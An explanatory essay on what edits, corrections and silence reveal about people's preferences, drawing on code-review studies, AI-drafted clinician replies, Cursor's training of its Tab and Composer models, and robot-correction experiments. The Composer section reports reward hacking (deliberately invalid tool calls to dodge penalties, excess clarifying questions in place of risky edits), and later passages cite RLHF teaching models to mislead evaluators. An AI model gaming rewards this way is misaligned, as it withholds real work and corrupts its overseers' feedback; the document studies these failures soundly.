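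Counting a later change to the file as agreement with the reviewer would therefore be wrong for nearly a third of the human comments. Even a change that does what the reviewer asked might have happened anyway. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites research in which 10% to 22% of the changes made during review did not come from review feedback. One revision can also address several comments. If three reviewers complain about three separate checks and the author moves all the checks into one shared function, the diff can't show which complaints persuaded her or whether she had already planned the move.

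A comment thread can also be closed without the problem being fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer points out that a function accepts a quantity of −3, although it should reject zero and negative numbers. The author reformats the code, and the review website marks the comment as outdated because the lines have moved. A later revision rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. The next revision is correct, but the one after it accepts zero again. Alenezi also built artificial histories with 441 such problems. In 72.9% of the cases where the problem was still present, a rule that treated outdated comments as resolved wrongly counted it as fixed. The real rate could be very different, because the histories were designed to include partial repairs and relapses.

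### Three histories of one diff

In an invented example, the assistant drafts a download function that tries a failing download ten times without pausing. The project squashes its commits, so the merged diff shows only the final version, which tries three times without pausing. At least three different histories could have produced that diff.

| What happened | What the author wanted | What the reviewer wanted |
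|---|---|---|
| The author changed ten to three before opening the pull request. The reviewer approved it without comment. | Three attempts | Unknown |
| The author submitted ten. The reviewer insisted on three to protect the server, and the author disagreed but complied. | Ten attempts | Three attempts |
| The author submitted ten. The reviewer asked for three with a pause between them, and the author agreed. They left the pause for later because a release was due. | Three attempts and a pause | Three attempts and a pause |

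A preference pair made from the draft and the merged version would rank three attempts above ten, which misrepresents the preference of the author who complied under protest. A model trained to imitate the merged version would also learn to leave out the pause, an omission that both people in the last history regard as a defect.

Each history ends in this same diff, so the diff gives no reason to favour one over another. The diff is still good evidence that this project will accept three attempts without a pause. That may be enough for a tool whose only job is to get pull requests merged, but not for one that will help the same author with her own project.

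### How far people revise agents' pull requests

Watanabe and colleagues collected 567 pull requests that developers had created with Claude Code between February and April 2025, and 567 that the same developers had written without it. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Among the merged pull requests, 54.9% of those created with Claude Code and 58.5% of the others contained a single commit, which the researchers counted as unrevised. This difference could be due to chance.

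Revisions were often large. For the median revised pull request from the agent, later commits changed 94% as many lines as the first submission had. Of the 214 revised pull requests, 47.7% included bug fixes, 29.0% documentation changes, 27.1% refactoring and 23.4% style changes. In 41.1% of the revised pull requests, at least one later commit named Claude as a co-author, so people did not make all the corrections themselves.

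Commit counts can understate or overstate how much an author revised the agent's code. An author who amends her only commit after every comment appears to have revised nothing, while one who planned from the start to add the tests in a second commit appears to have corrected the agent. The similar figure for pull requests written without the agent also suggests that many revisions are a normal part of programming and have little to do with the quality of its draft.

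For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the discussions on 364 merged pull requests from five agents, all with some human comment. The agent revised its work after feedback in 7.7% of them, and a reviewer added commits in another 7.7%. They found no sign of either in 79.1%, and 5.5% were unclear. The combined 15.4% is much lower than the 45.1% that Watanabe and colleagues counted as revised, partly because Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues counted a second commit only if it followed feedback or came from a reviewer.

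The overall share also depends on the mix of agents. Reviewers had visibly shaped 29 of the 49 pull requests from Copilot but one of the 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Without Codex, the overall share would be 28%. Peralta and colleagues suggest that the differences are partly due to the projects, since some have stricter automatic checks and expect more rounds of review. A low revision rate may therefore reflect a project's habits more than its developers' satisfaction with the code.

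According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the average project merges 34.5% of its agent-written pull requests and 30.5% of its human-written ones without human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) notes that a maintainer may still have read the code without leaving a comment. When people comment on an agent's pull request, about a quarter of their comments are commands to the agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Such a command shows what the reviewer wants more directly than the revised code does, but it is not part of the merged diff.

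Much of the correcting may also happen before a pull request exists. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses logs of developers' sessions with coding agents and distinguishes two measures. The code survival rate is the share of the agent's final lines that the developer kept unchanged. Coding efficiency is the number of surviving lines divided by all the lines the agent wrote, including those it later replaced itself. If an agent writes 100 lines, then rewrites 40 of them, and the developer keeps 90 of the resulting 100, the survival rate is 90% but the efficiency is 90/140, or 64%. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a finding from the same data that only 44% of agent-written code survives into final commits. Readers would need to know how much of the other 56% the agents overwrote themselves before attributing it to developers' dissatisfaction.

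Corrections continue after the merge, and several research groups have compared how long agents' code and human code last. Their results disagree. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* that the result can depend on how survival is measured. They followed 854,139 lines from 215 projects and repeated the comparison with different methods. Under nearly all the methods, code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

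Researchers ran 22 analyses across projects of how soon developers changed code written by Devin, an autonomous agent. A single commit often changes many lines of the same project at once. When the researchers accounted for this, only three analyses showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. When they instead treated every line as independent, 15 showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner.

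The reasons identified for the later changes depended just as much on the method. Simple keyword rules applied to the commits suggested that people modified Devin's code for different reasons than human code. Labels from language models, which agreed much better with human readers' labels, showed no such difference. Under every method, however, people rather than agents made most of the later changes to the agents' code.

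## What does it mean when a person changes nothing?

People left many of the machine drafts in the studies above unchanged, including more than half of the Russian translations in Berger and colleagues' data. The preference perceptron learns nothing from such records, imitation trains the model to reproduce the draft, and a method that penalizes edit distance treats the draft as perfect.

### Four reasons to leave a draft alone

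Suppose the assistant drafts a second letter about the boiler, and the log contains no edits to it. The tenant may have read the letter and been happy with it, or may have missed a mistake, such as the wrong flat number. The tenant may also have noticed a fault, such as confusing paragraph order, but decided that fixing it would take too long. Or the tenant may have closed the assistant without using the draft and typed a message to the landlord on a phone.

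A learner should draw a different conclusion in each case. A happy tenant wants more letters like this one. A tenant who missed the wrong flat number still wants the right one, so a model that treats the lack of edits as approval learns the opposite of what they want. A tenant who had no time to move the paragraphs would prefer a better order next time. If the tenant wrote the message on a phone, the log doesn't contain the end state. Software that records whether the tenant pressed "send" can usually detect this last case, but nothing in the text of an unedited letter distinguishes the other three.

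### When is an edit worth making?

A person who notices a fault can compare what a correction would gain with what it would cost. A simple stopping rule is to keep editing as long as some change satisfies

E[U(z′) − U(z)] > k(z, z′)

and to stop when none does. Here z is the text as it stands, z′ is the text after the change, and k is the cost of the change in time and attention, in the same units as utility. E stands for the expected value, which the rule needs because a rewrite may turn out no better than the original.

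In this invented example, the unit is a minute of the tenant's time. The gain is the number of minutes the tenant would give up to have the fault corrected. Writing a new letter from scratch would take 15 minutes.

| Draft | Fault the tenant notices | Gain from fixing it | Cost of fixing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A slightly stiff closing line | 1 | 2 | Sent unchanged |
| B | Paragraphs in a confusing order | 8 | 10 | Sent unchanged |
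| C | Wrong flat number | 6 | 0.5 | Corrected |

Draft A is nearly perfect and draft B has a serious fault, but the log is the same for both. A learner that counts edits would also rank B above C, although the fault in B matters more to the tenant.

When the tenant changes nothing, we can still infer that no fault they noticed matters more to them than the effort of fixing it. A wrong flat number takes seconds to correct, so if they noticed it and left it, it must matter very little to them. We can infer much less about the order of the paragraphs, which takes more work to change. If the tenant couldn't fix a fault, we can't infer anything about how much it matters to them from the fact that they left it.

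A faster typist, who could write an equally good letter in 7 minutes, would throw draft B away, because the gain of 8 outweighs the 7 minutes needed to start again. The amount of editing therefore doesn't rise steadily as drafts get worse. A draft with a trivial fault gets no edits, one with an important fault that is easy to fix gets some, and one bad enough to abandon gets none.

The same rule applies to reading. Suppose that rereading a letter takes a minute and always reveals any serious fault, and that correcting a serious fault saves 5 minutes, after subtracting the time the edit takes. If one letter in four has a serious fault, rereading saves 1.25 minutes on average, so the tenant rereads every letter and none goes out with a serious fault. If the assistant improves so that only one letter in ten has a serious fault, rereading saves only half a minute on average, so the tenant stops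 doing it and a tenth of the letters go out with a serious fault. Stopping is sensible for the tenant, who loses half a minute per letter instead of spending a whole one. But in the assistant's log, edits fall from a quarter of letters to none, which looks like perfection, even though more faulty letters now reach the landlord.

### Doctors who answer patients with AI drafts

More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians answer patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts a reply, and a doctor or nurse decides what to send.

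PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation, published by Biro and colleagues in 2025, that tested how often doctors correct faulty drafts. Twenty primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

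epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, and that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The average physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. If seven to nine physicians sent a given draft unedited and at least 13 missed its error, then at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in.

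The simulation's results also put an upper limit on how much evidence an empty edit could have provided about these drafts. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts untouched. Even if they had sent every sound draft untouched, the likelihood ratio in favour of a sound draft would have been between 2.2 and 2.9, which is still in the "bare mention" class. They probably edited some of the sound drafts, which would make the ratio lower.

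Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were correct, much like the tenant who stops rereading. In the survey afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe. The researchers examined the physicians' edits, which don't show what each physician noticed. Some may have seen a fault and left it because no real patient was waiting for an answer. That might explain why a misspelled medicine went uncorrected, but it is hard to believe that many physicians recognised a possible blood clot and chose not to add a warning.

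### Low use and heavy editing in real clinics

Studies of real clinics seem at first to show the opposite. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. Each draft had two buttons next to it, "start with draft" and "start blank reply". When a draft was available, the average clinician used it for 20% of replies. The rate was 15% for primary care physicians and other advanced practitioners, and 44% for the clinical pharmacists who worked with them. Clinicians who sent more replies tended to use drafts less, so the share across all replies with a draft available was only about 14%.

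Other hospitals had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists two more deployments with rates of 12% and 17.5%. In the second, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 366 studies and reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them.

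These results are compatible with the simulation. Biro and colleagues asked physicians to review every draft they received, while clinicians at Stanford could ignore a draft and start again, so they used only the drafts they chose to work with. The Stanford researchers measured use and time, not whether errors remained in the replies. Frequent editing doesn't guarantee that errors are removed either, since some of the simulated replies contained both an edit and the original error.

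In a live clinic, most untouched drafts are ones that nobody used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covered 75 professionals in a New York health system, who used 19.4% of drafts overall. The software wrote a draft for every message, but 80% of the messages received no reply. A learner that counted those untouched drafts as successes would learn mostly from text that no patient saw.

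The time that editing takes helps to explain why clinicians discard drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared AI replies with real ones, then analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their physicians. The researchers concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. Timothy Burdick, a physician on the team, suggests in Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* that this can happen when 75% of a message needs changing. The team also found that shorter drafts save time because they are easier to edit. Under the stopping rule, shorter drafts should also receive more corrections, so switching to them could make an assistant more useful but make it look worse by its edit counts.

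A sentence that a person leaves unchanged can be as hard to interpret as a whole draft left unchanged. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied 122 physicians in San Diego, 52 of whom had access to drafts. With drafts, physicians spent about 22% longer reading before they began a reply, and their replies were about 18% longer, but their writing time did not change significantly. In one example, the draft opened by saying it was good to hear that the patient's knee had improved, then suggested an X-ray or physical therapy for the patient's elbow. The physician kept the opening but replaced the advice, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much and that an examination should come first.

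Some physicians in this study liked the drafts' warm tone, and others found it "overly nice". Physicians in either group might leave a friendly opening in place because it does no harm and deleting it takes effort. They have more reason to correct a mistake in the medical advice, since it could hurt the patient.

### What happens when a model earns a reward for silence?

So far the draft has stayed the same while the person decided what to do with it. If a developer rewards a model for drafts that people leave alone, the drafts will change too, and training will favour anything that keeps people quiet. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, has published an unusually frank account of this. (The editor became Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports.)

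Cursor first used the method on Tab, which suggests the programmer's next change. In 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained it with a simple reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show the suggestion only when p is above 25%. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions would have hardly changed if programmers were otherwise equally active. The model had mainly stopped showing suggestions that people would have rejected.

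Doing nothing counts as rejecting a suggestion in grey text, but as approving a draft that is already in place. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system for suggestions, which records a rejection if the user doesn't press tab within ten seconds. A programmer who steps away is counted as rejecting the suggestion and approving the draft, although they may have looked at neither.

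### Training Composer on its users

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which can read files, run commands and edit programs. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher rewards. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. The new version must pass tests, including the company's own benchmark, before it reaches users. The cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because training on data from an older version would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helped.

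Cursor ran A/B tests that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. The agent's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. Composer may have written better code, but the same changes in persistence and follow-ups would appear if its remaining faults had become harder to spot. A faster agent may also receive fewer complaints.

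In another 2026 post, *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain how Cursor evaluates the software around its models. Its "Keep Rate" is the share of an agent's changes that remain after fixed intervals, much like GitHub's persistence measures for Copilot. A language model also reads users' replies to judge whether they were satisfied. Heule and Katz regard a pasted error report as a reliable sign of failure, and a user who moves on to the next feature as "a strong signal the agent did its job". The error report is good evidence because the program has failed and the user has noticed. Moving on is weaker evidence because users also move on when they miss a fault or decide to tolerate it.

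### Two ways of avoiding a bad score

Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer learned to earn better rewards without doing better work. One involves the tool calls that Composer often has to make, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, which seems reasonable because an invalid call doesn't test the code that should have followed. But this meant an invalid call could never earn a negative reward, and Composer learned to make one on purpose on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

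In the other case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so code it never wrote could not lower its score. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward made it stop asking, and without a change the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and adjusted the reward until the rate was stable.

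An invented reward shows why this happened. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user removes it, while a question earns 0. If the user keeps an edit with probability p, its expected reward is 2p − 1, so a question scores better whenever p is below 50%. Cursor gave Tab the same incentive on purpose. A programmer who is typing loses little if Tab shows nothing, but someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug still has the bug after a question. Subtracting 0.5 for each question would make an edit the better choice whenever p is above 25%. But it would also discourage useful questions, so the penalty would ideally depend on whether the request was really ambiguous.

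In both cases Composer scored better by producing nothing that a user could correct. An assistant that drafts letters could do something similar if its reward depended only on how few edits people make. It could write bland letters that people have little reason to object to, or letters with faults that are tedious to fix. Draft B in the table above, with its confusing paragraph order, would earn as much as draft A.

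### Are real users harder to fool than a benchmark?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes this kind of cheating more likely but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are "less forgiving" because they are trying to get something done. Each attempt to exploit the reward becomes a bug report that helps the company improve its training.

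This argument works well for faults that users run into. A program can crash or fail a test whether or not anyone read it carefully, so programmers have a check that the tenant and the physicians lack. Keep Rate can also reflect a fault found before the last measurement. But Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a security hole may go unnoticed for months. Cursor caught the excess questions by monitoring the editing rate, which fell visibly. That monitoring would not have caught a model that kept editing at the usual rate but made its errors less obvious.

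Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but users' responses can reflect only what users know. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) defines a failure as visible if the user noticed and reacted, for instance by correcting the AI or repeating the request. A failure is invisible if the user did not catch or react to it, and such a user may even thank the AI. One conversation can contain both, as when a user corrects a factual error but doesn't notice that the AI ignored part of the request.

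Training on approval can produce more of these failures. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models trained with an imperfect reward to models rewarded only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. The accurate reward made the models correct more often, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. The imperfect reward raised approval much more, and it led people to accept wrong work more often. In question answering, part of the difference arose because the accurate reward did not improve the models' explanations, so evaluators were often unsure about the answers. In programming, evaluators of the accurately trained model became more confident and better at judging when it was right.

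Those evaluators were judging work for a study, while Cursor's users have to keep working with the code. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) comes closer to learning on the job, although its users were simulated and its models had only 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. One judge was a separate language model that read the user's request and reaction but never saw the result.

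On a simulated shopping site, where users knew whether they had got the right product, the results depended heavily on how well the judge interpreted users' reactions. An early version rated "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with more than 90% confidence. The next version also mistook polite resignation for success, and three of its five runs collapsed after training on failures on the first night. The final version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored silence and users who moved on. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to models trained on the true outcomes. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 the models did no better than ones that judged their own work.

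In a simulated customer service task, the customers saw only the conversation and could not check whether the agent had done what it promised. The judge read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. A judge that was better at reading reactions could not have fixed this, because the customers did not know the agent had failed.

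The 80% probably depends a good deal on how often such small models fail. Suppose customers thank the agent for every success and for 40% of failures. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, 78% of the thanks are for failures. If it succeeds 90% of the time, about 4% are. A strong coding agent should be closer to the second case, so when its users change nothing, the work may well be correct most of the time. But the failures that users miss earn the same reward as successes, and continued training can increase their share if they are easier to produce than correct work.

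Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for hours before returning to the user. They expect feedback to become rarer but "crisper", because the user will evaluate a complete outcome. A complete outcome makes it easier to see whether the agent finished the job, but it also takes more work to check. By the stopping rule, a programmer who would read 20 changed lines may not read 2,000. If the program seems to run, they may move on to the next feature.

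## What if the person could not make the output they wanted?

A person may notice a fault and want it fixed, but lack the skill or tools to fix it. Suppose the assistant drafts a mild letter to a landlord about the boiler. The tenant wants a firm letter that cites the landlord's legal duty to make repairs, but doesn't know the law, so the tenant just adds "Please fix this by Friday" and sends it. A neighbour with the same draft knows the law but adds only the same sentence, because a legal threat would start a quarrel. The two letters are identical, so a learner that assumes both people could have written the legal letter will conclude that both decided against it.

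Coactive learning avoids this mistake by comparing the correction only with the draft, and Misra and colleagues rule it out by assuming that the person can always produce the best response. Any method that compares the correction with other possible outputs must assume something about which of them the person could have produced.

### How a missing option changes the evidence

In the choice model from the first section, the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility (with β, the person's reliability, set to 1). Suppose the three possible letters have these utilities:

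| Letter | If the person wants the legal letter | If the person wants only the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0 | 0 |
| Draft plus a deadline (partial fix) | 2 | 4 |
| Legal letter (full fix) | 4 | 2 |

The exponentials of 0, 2 and 4 are 1, 7.4 and 54.6, which add up to 63. Someone who can write all three letters sends the partial fix with probability 7.4/63, or 12%, if they want the legal letter, and 54.6/63, or 87%, if they want only the deadline. The partial fix then favours "only the deadline" by 7.4 to 1.

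If the person could not have written the legal letter, it drops out of both sums. The probabilities become 7.4/8.4, or 88%, and 54.6/55.6, or 98%, and their ratio falls to 1.1 to 1. A learner that starts from even odds should move to 53%, but it moves to 88% if it wrongly assumes that the legal letter was available.

The partial fix is still good evidence that the person wanted a firmer letter, but it is almost no evidence of how much firmer. A third kind of person might like mild letters, and value the draft at 4, the partial fix at 2 and the legal letter at 0. With only the first two letters available, this person adds the deadline 12% of the time, compared with 88% for someone who wants the legal letter. The partial fix is therefore 7.4 times as likely to come from the person who wants a firmer letter, if both kinds of person are equally common.

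More data makes the mistake worse. After five partial fixes from the same tenant, a learner that assumes the legal letter was always available raises 7.4 to the fifth power and gets odds of about 22,000 to 1, when the correct odds are 1.7 to 1. A more reliable person is also easier to misread. With β at 2, the mistaken ratio for a single letter is 55 to 1, and the correct one is 1.02 to 1.

Inability can also be a matter of degree. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that the usual choice model assumes people are equally reliable about every feature of an output. This assumption may fail when their attention is limited or some parts of the task are harder than others, so the paper gives each feature its own β. If a tenant can control a letter's tone well but its structure badly, a learner should draw weaker conclusions from the structure. In the example with all three letters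 available, lowering β to 0.5 would reduce the ratio from 7.4 to 2.7.

### Wrong assumptions about the options

Freedman and colleagues use the example of a shopper to illustrate the problem. A supermarket stocks an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull packet with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

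They classify such mistakes by whether the person could have chosen the best option, and by how the options the learner assumes differ from the real ones. The best option is the one that is best for the person among all the options, real or assumed. They leave out cases where the person does something the learner thought impossible, since the learner can then tell that its assumptions are wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour.

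| Class | Could the person choose the best option? | Options the learner assumes | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | All the real ones and some others | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Some of the real ones and some others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | All the real ones and some others | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Some of the real ones and some others | 2.059 |

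The regret figures come from simulations in which a person demonstrates a route across a grid of 20 by 20 squares, some of them covered in lava. For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of real and assumed option sets in each of four grids. The simulated person showed the best route among the real options. The learner inferred what the person valued as if they had chosen from the assumed options, then used that to plan its own route. Regret is how much worse this route was than the route of a learner that assumed the correct options. It can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes makes a learner more confident in the truth.

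Median regret was zero in every class, so the mistake often made no difference to the route. The averages differ because a few cases had very high regret, nearly all in B3, where the largest was 24.7. In one B3 example, the person had only two poor routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route the learner considered was shorter and crossed less lava, so the learner concluded that the person liked long routes and lava, when they disliked both.

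Suppose that, in the boiler example, the tenant wants the legal letter but can only keep the draft or add a deadline, and adds the deadline. The learner is deciding whether this tenant prefers firm letters or mild ones, with the utilities given above.

| Options the learner assumes | What it concludes from the deadline |
|---|---|
| Draft, partial fix (correct) | 7.4 to 1 for firm |
| Draft, partial fix, legal letter (B2) | Even odds |
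| Partial fix, legal letter (B3) | 7.4 to 1 for mild |
| Partial fix only (A1) | Even odds |

In the third row, the learner has added an option the tenant didn't have and left out one the tenant rejected. A developer could easily make this mistake by comparing the sent letter with other finished letters but not with the draft.

A small error about which routes the person considered can cause high regret. In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considers only routes that end at the goal, because people tend to hear "goal" as "end". The learner treated the goal as one feature among several and also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This one extra route produced a regret of 0.67, about three times the B2 average.

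### Is it safer to assume too much or too little?

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set of assumed options, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice. In their example, someone steering a robot arm with a joystick wants it to carry a cup of coffee upright, but even their best attempt spills most of the coffee. A robot that compares the attempt with every movement the arm could make finds many that spill less, and concludes that the person wanted to spill the coffee.

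They prove two worst-case results for a person who always picks the best available option. A learner that assumes the person had more options than they did can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes fewer can at worst learn nothing, because if it assumes the person had only one option, that choice fits every possible reward. The last row of the table above is an example.

The disagreement is mostly about which cases matter. A2 is harmless because the person could already choose the best option and would have turned down the extra ones. But the coffee drinker would have chosen a steadier movement if they could. Freedman and colleagues' case for large sets also rests on an average of −0.04 over 24 simulated pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.49, and they note that real people's options are not random. Jonnavittula and Losey's advice is better supported for someone who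 can't make the output they want.

(The two papers also disagree about confidence. In the simulations, learners that assumed extra options tended to be less sure of themselves than they should have been, while the proofs make them too sure. The likely reason is that the learners in the simulations allowed for mistakes by the person, and the proofs don't.)

Watching someone for longer is a poor way to find out what they can do, because people rarely demonstrate their worse options. Jonnavittula and Losey consider a person who can either tilt the cup or turn it over. With β at 5, the chance that this person turns it over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Their algorithm instead generates alternatives that are similar to the demonstration or simpler, for example by adding noise to the movement. These alternatives spill more coffee, so the robot infers that the person was trying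 to keep it in the cup. In simulations and a user study, the algorithm recovered people's objectives better than existing methods. Presumably it could misread someone who tilts the cup on purpose, since noisy versions of a careful pour also spill more.

A learner can also treat the tenant's ability as uncertain. Suppose it gives even odds that the tenant could have written the legal letter. Averaged over both cases, one partial fix favours "only the deadline" by 1.9 to 1. If the tenant's ability stays the same from letter to letter, five partial fixes favour it by only 2.6 to 1, since a tenant who can't write the legal letter would also send five partial fixes. The learner would need other evidence of what the tenant can do, such as one letter in which the tenant cites the law correctly.

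### Two robot arms and a bag of groceries

Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, tested what a learner can infer when nobody can make a fully satisfactory correction. Two robot arms carry a bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. A person wants the arms to move the bag to the other side without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the right place distorts the bag until the person pushes the second arm the same way. However skilfully the person pushes, the bag is out of shape for parts of the final path.

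τ₀ is the path the arms planned to follow, which corresponds to the draft. After each push, the software bends the rest of the path in that direction, producing τ₁, τ₂ and so on up to τ_K, the end state. A candidate reward gives each path a utility U(τ), a weighted sum of features such as reaching the right place and keeping the bag in shape. Li and colleagues compared three ways of calculating how likely the corrections are under each candidate reward. All three assume that people want a good path and dislike effort, and μ sets how much effort counts.

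The *Final* model looks only at the original path and the last one:

P(τ_K | U) ∝ exp[ U(τ_K) − μ‖τ_K − τ₀‖² ]

The *Independent* model scores each push as if it were the only one, then multiplies the results:

P(τᵢ | U) ∝ exp[ U(τᵢ) − μ‖τᵢ − τᵢ′‖² ]

Here τᵢ′ is the path the robots were following when the person made push i.

The *Sequence* model scores all the pushes together:

P(τ₁, …, τ_K | U) ∝ exp(D), where D = Σ ρ^(K−i) U(τᵢ) − μ Σ ‖aᵢ‖²

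The size of push i is ‖aᵢ‖, and ρ gives earlier paths less weight. The intermediate paths count because people are unlikely to crush the groceries halfway through to save a push. To turn D into a likelihood, Li and colleagues divide exp(D) by the highest value that any K corrections could achieve under the same reward. This compares the person with someone who also had K pushes, so it doesn't require a perfect path. A reward gets a low likelihood if it makes some of the pushes pointless. For instance, someone who didn't care about the bag would have had little reason to restore its shape.

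An invented example shows how the Independent model goes wrong. Each push is worth 1 because it brings the bag closer to the right place. For a person who cares about the bag's shape, the first push also loses 1.5 by distorting the bag, and the second push restores that 1.5. If we ignore effort and treat each push as a separate choice between pushing and doing nothing, this person makes the first push 38% of the time and the second 92% of the time, so the chance of both is 35%. A person who doesn't care about the shape makes each push 73% of the time, so the chance of both is 53%. Seeing both pushes is then evidence that the person doesn't care, which is the wrong conclusion. If we instead treat the correction as one choice between doing nothing, stopping after the first push and making both, the person who cares makes both pushes 82% of the time and the other person 67% of the time, so seeing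 both is evidence that the person cares.

### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, fifteen people used the arrow keys in a web browser to correct a simulated robot, or a team of two, heading for the wrong place. The robots were also supposed to avoid a danger zone, keep the journey short and, in the team, stay in formation. People could correct only one robot at a time.

With a single robot, the Final model was about as accurate as the Sequence model, because people could bring one robot close to its ideal path, and that path was enough to identify what they wanted. With two robots, the Final model's accuracy dropped sharply, to below the Sequence model's. Li and colleagues think this happened because even the best possible corrections left a final path that fitted more than one reward.

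In the second experiment, nine people pushed two real robot arms carrying a grocery bag, in five episodes each. The software had to choose among three candidate rewards.

| Model | Correct | Accuracy | Standard deviation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 37 of 45 | 82.2% | 22.0 points |
| Final | 24 of 45 | 53.3% | 13.3 points |
| Independent | 14 of 45 | 31.1% | 27.0 points |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the Independent model did no better than chance. It had a record of every push, while the Final model had only the two paths, yet the Final model was right much more often. A detailed record can therefore be worse than none if the learner treats each step as a complete statement of what the person wants. The Independent model sometimes favoured the correct reward at first, then moved away from it as more corrections arrived.

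Nine people is a small sample, and accuracy varied a lot between them. The standard error of the Sequence model's average is about 8 points, so its 29-point lead over the Final model is probably real but could be considerably smaller or larger. The researchers also chose the goals, told each participant which features mattered most, and demonstrated the path they had in mind, because they needed a known goal to check the software's answer. People at home may have vaguer goals or change their minds halfway through. The researchers also told participants to correct the robots as well as possible with as little physical effort as possible, which is very close to what the Sequence model assumes. The model would fit less well for someone who pushes at random to see what happens or gives up in irritation. Choosing among three rewards is also much easier than working out a reward from nothing.

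### Later work on corrections to robots

No replication of the bag experiment seems to have appeared, but other researchers have looked for further evidence in how people correct robots. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied when people step in. They trained a model to predict when people would interrupt a robot's movement, given its goal, and then used the model in reverse to infer the goal from the time of the interruption. The timing, combined with where the person grasped the robot and the direction of the first push, helped identify the goal before the correction was complete. It added little once the exact place where the person let go was known.

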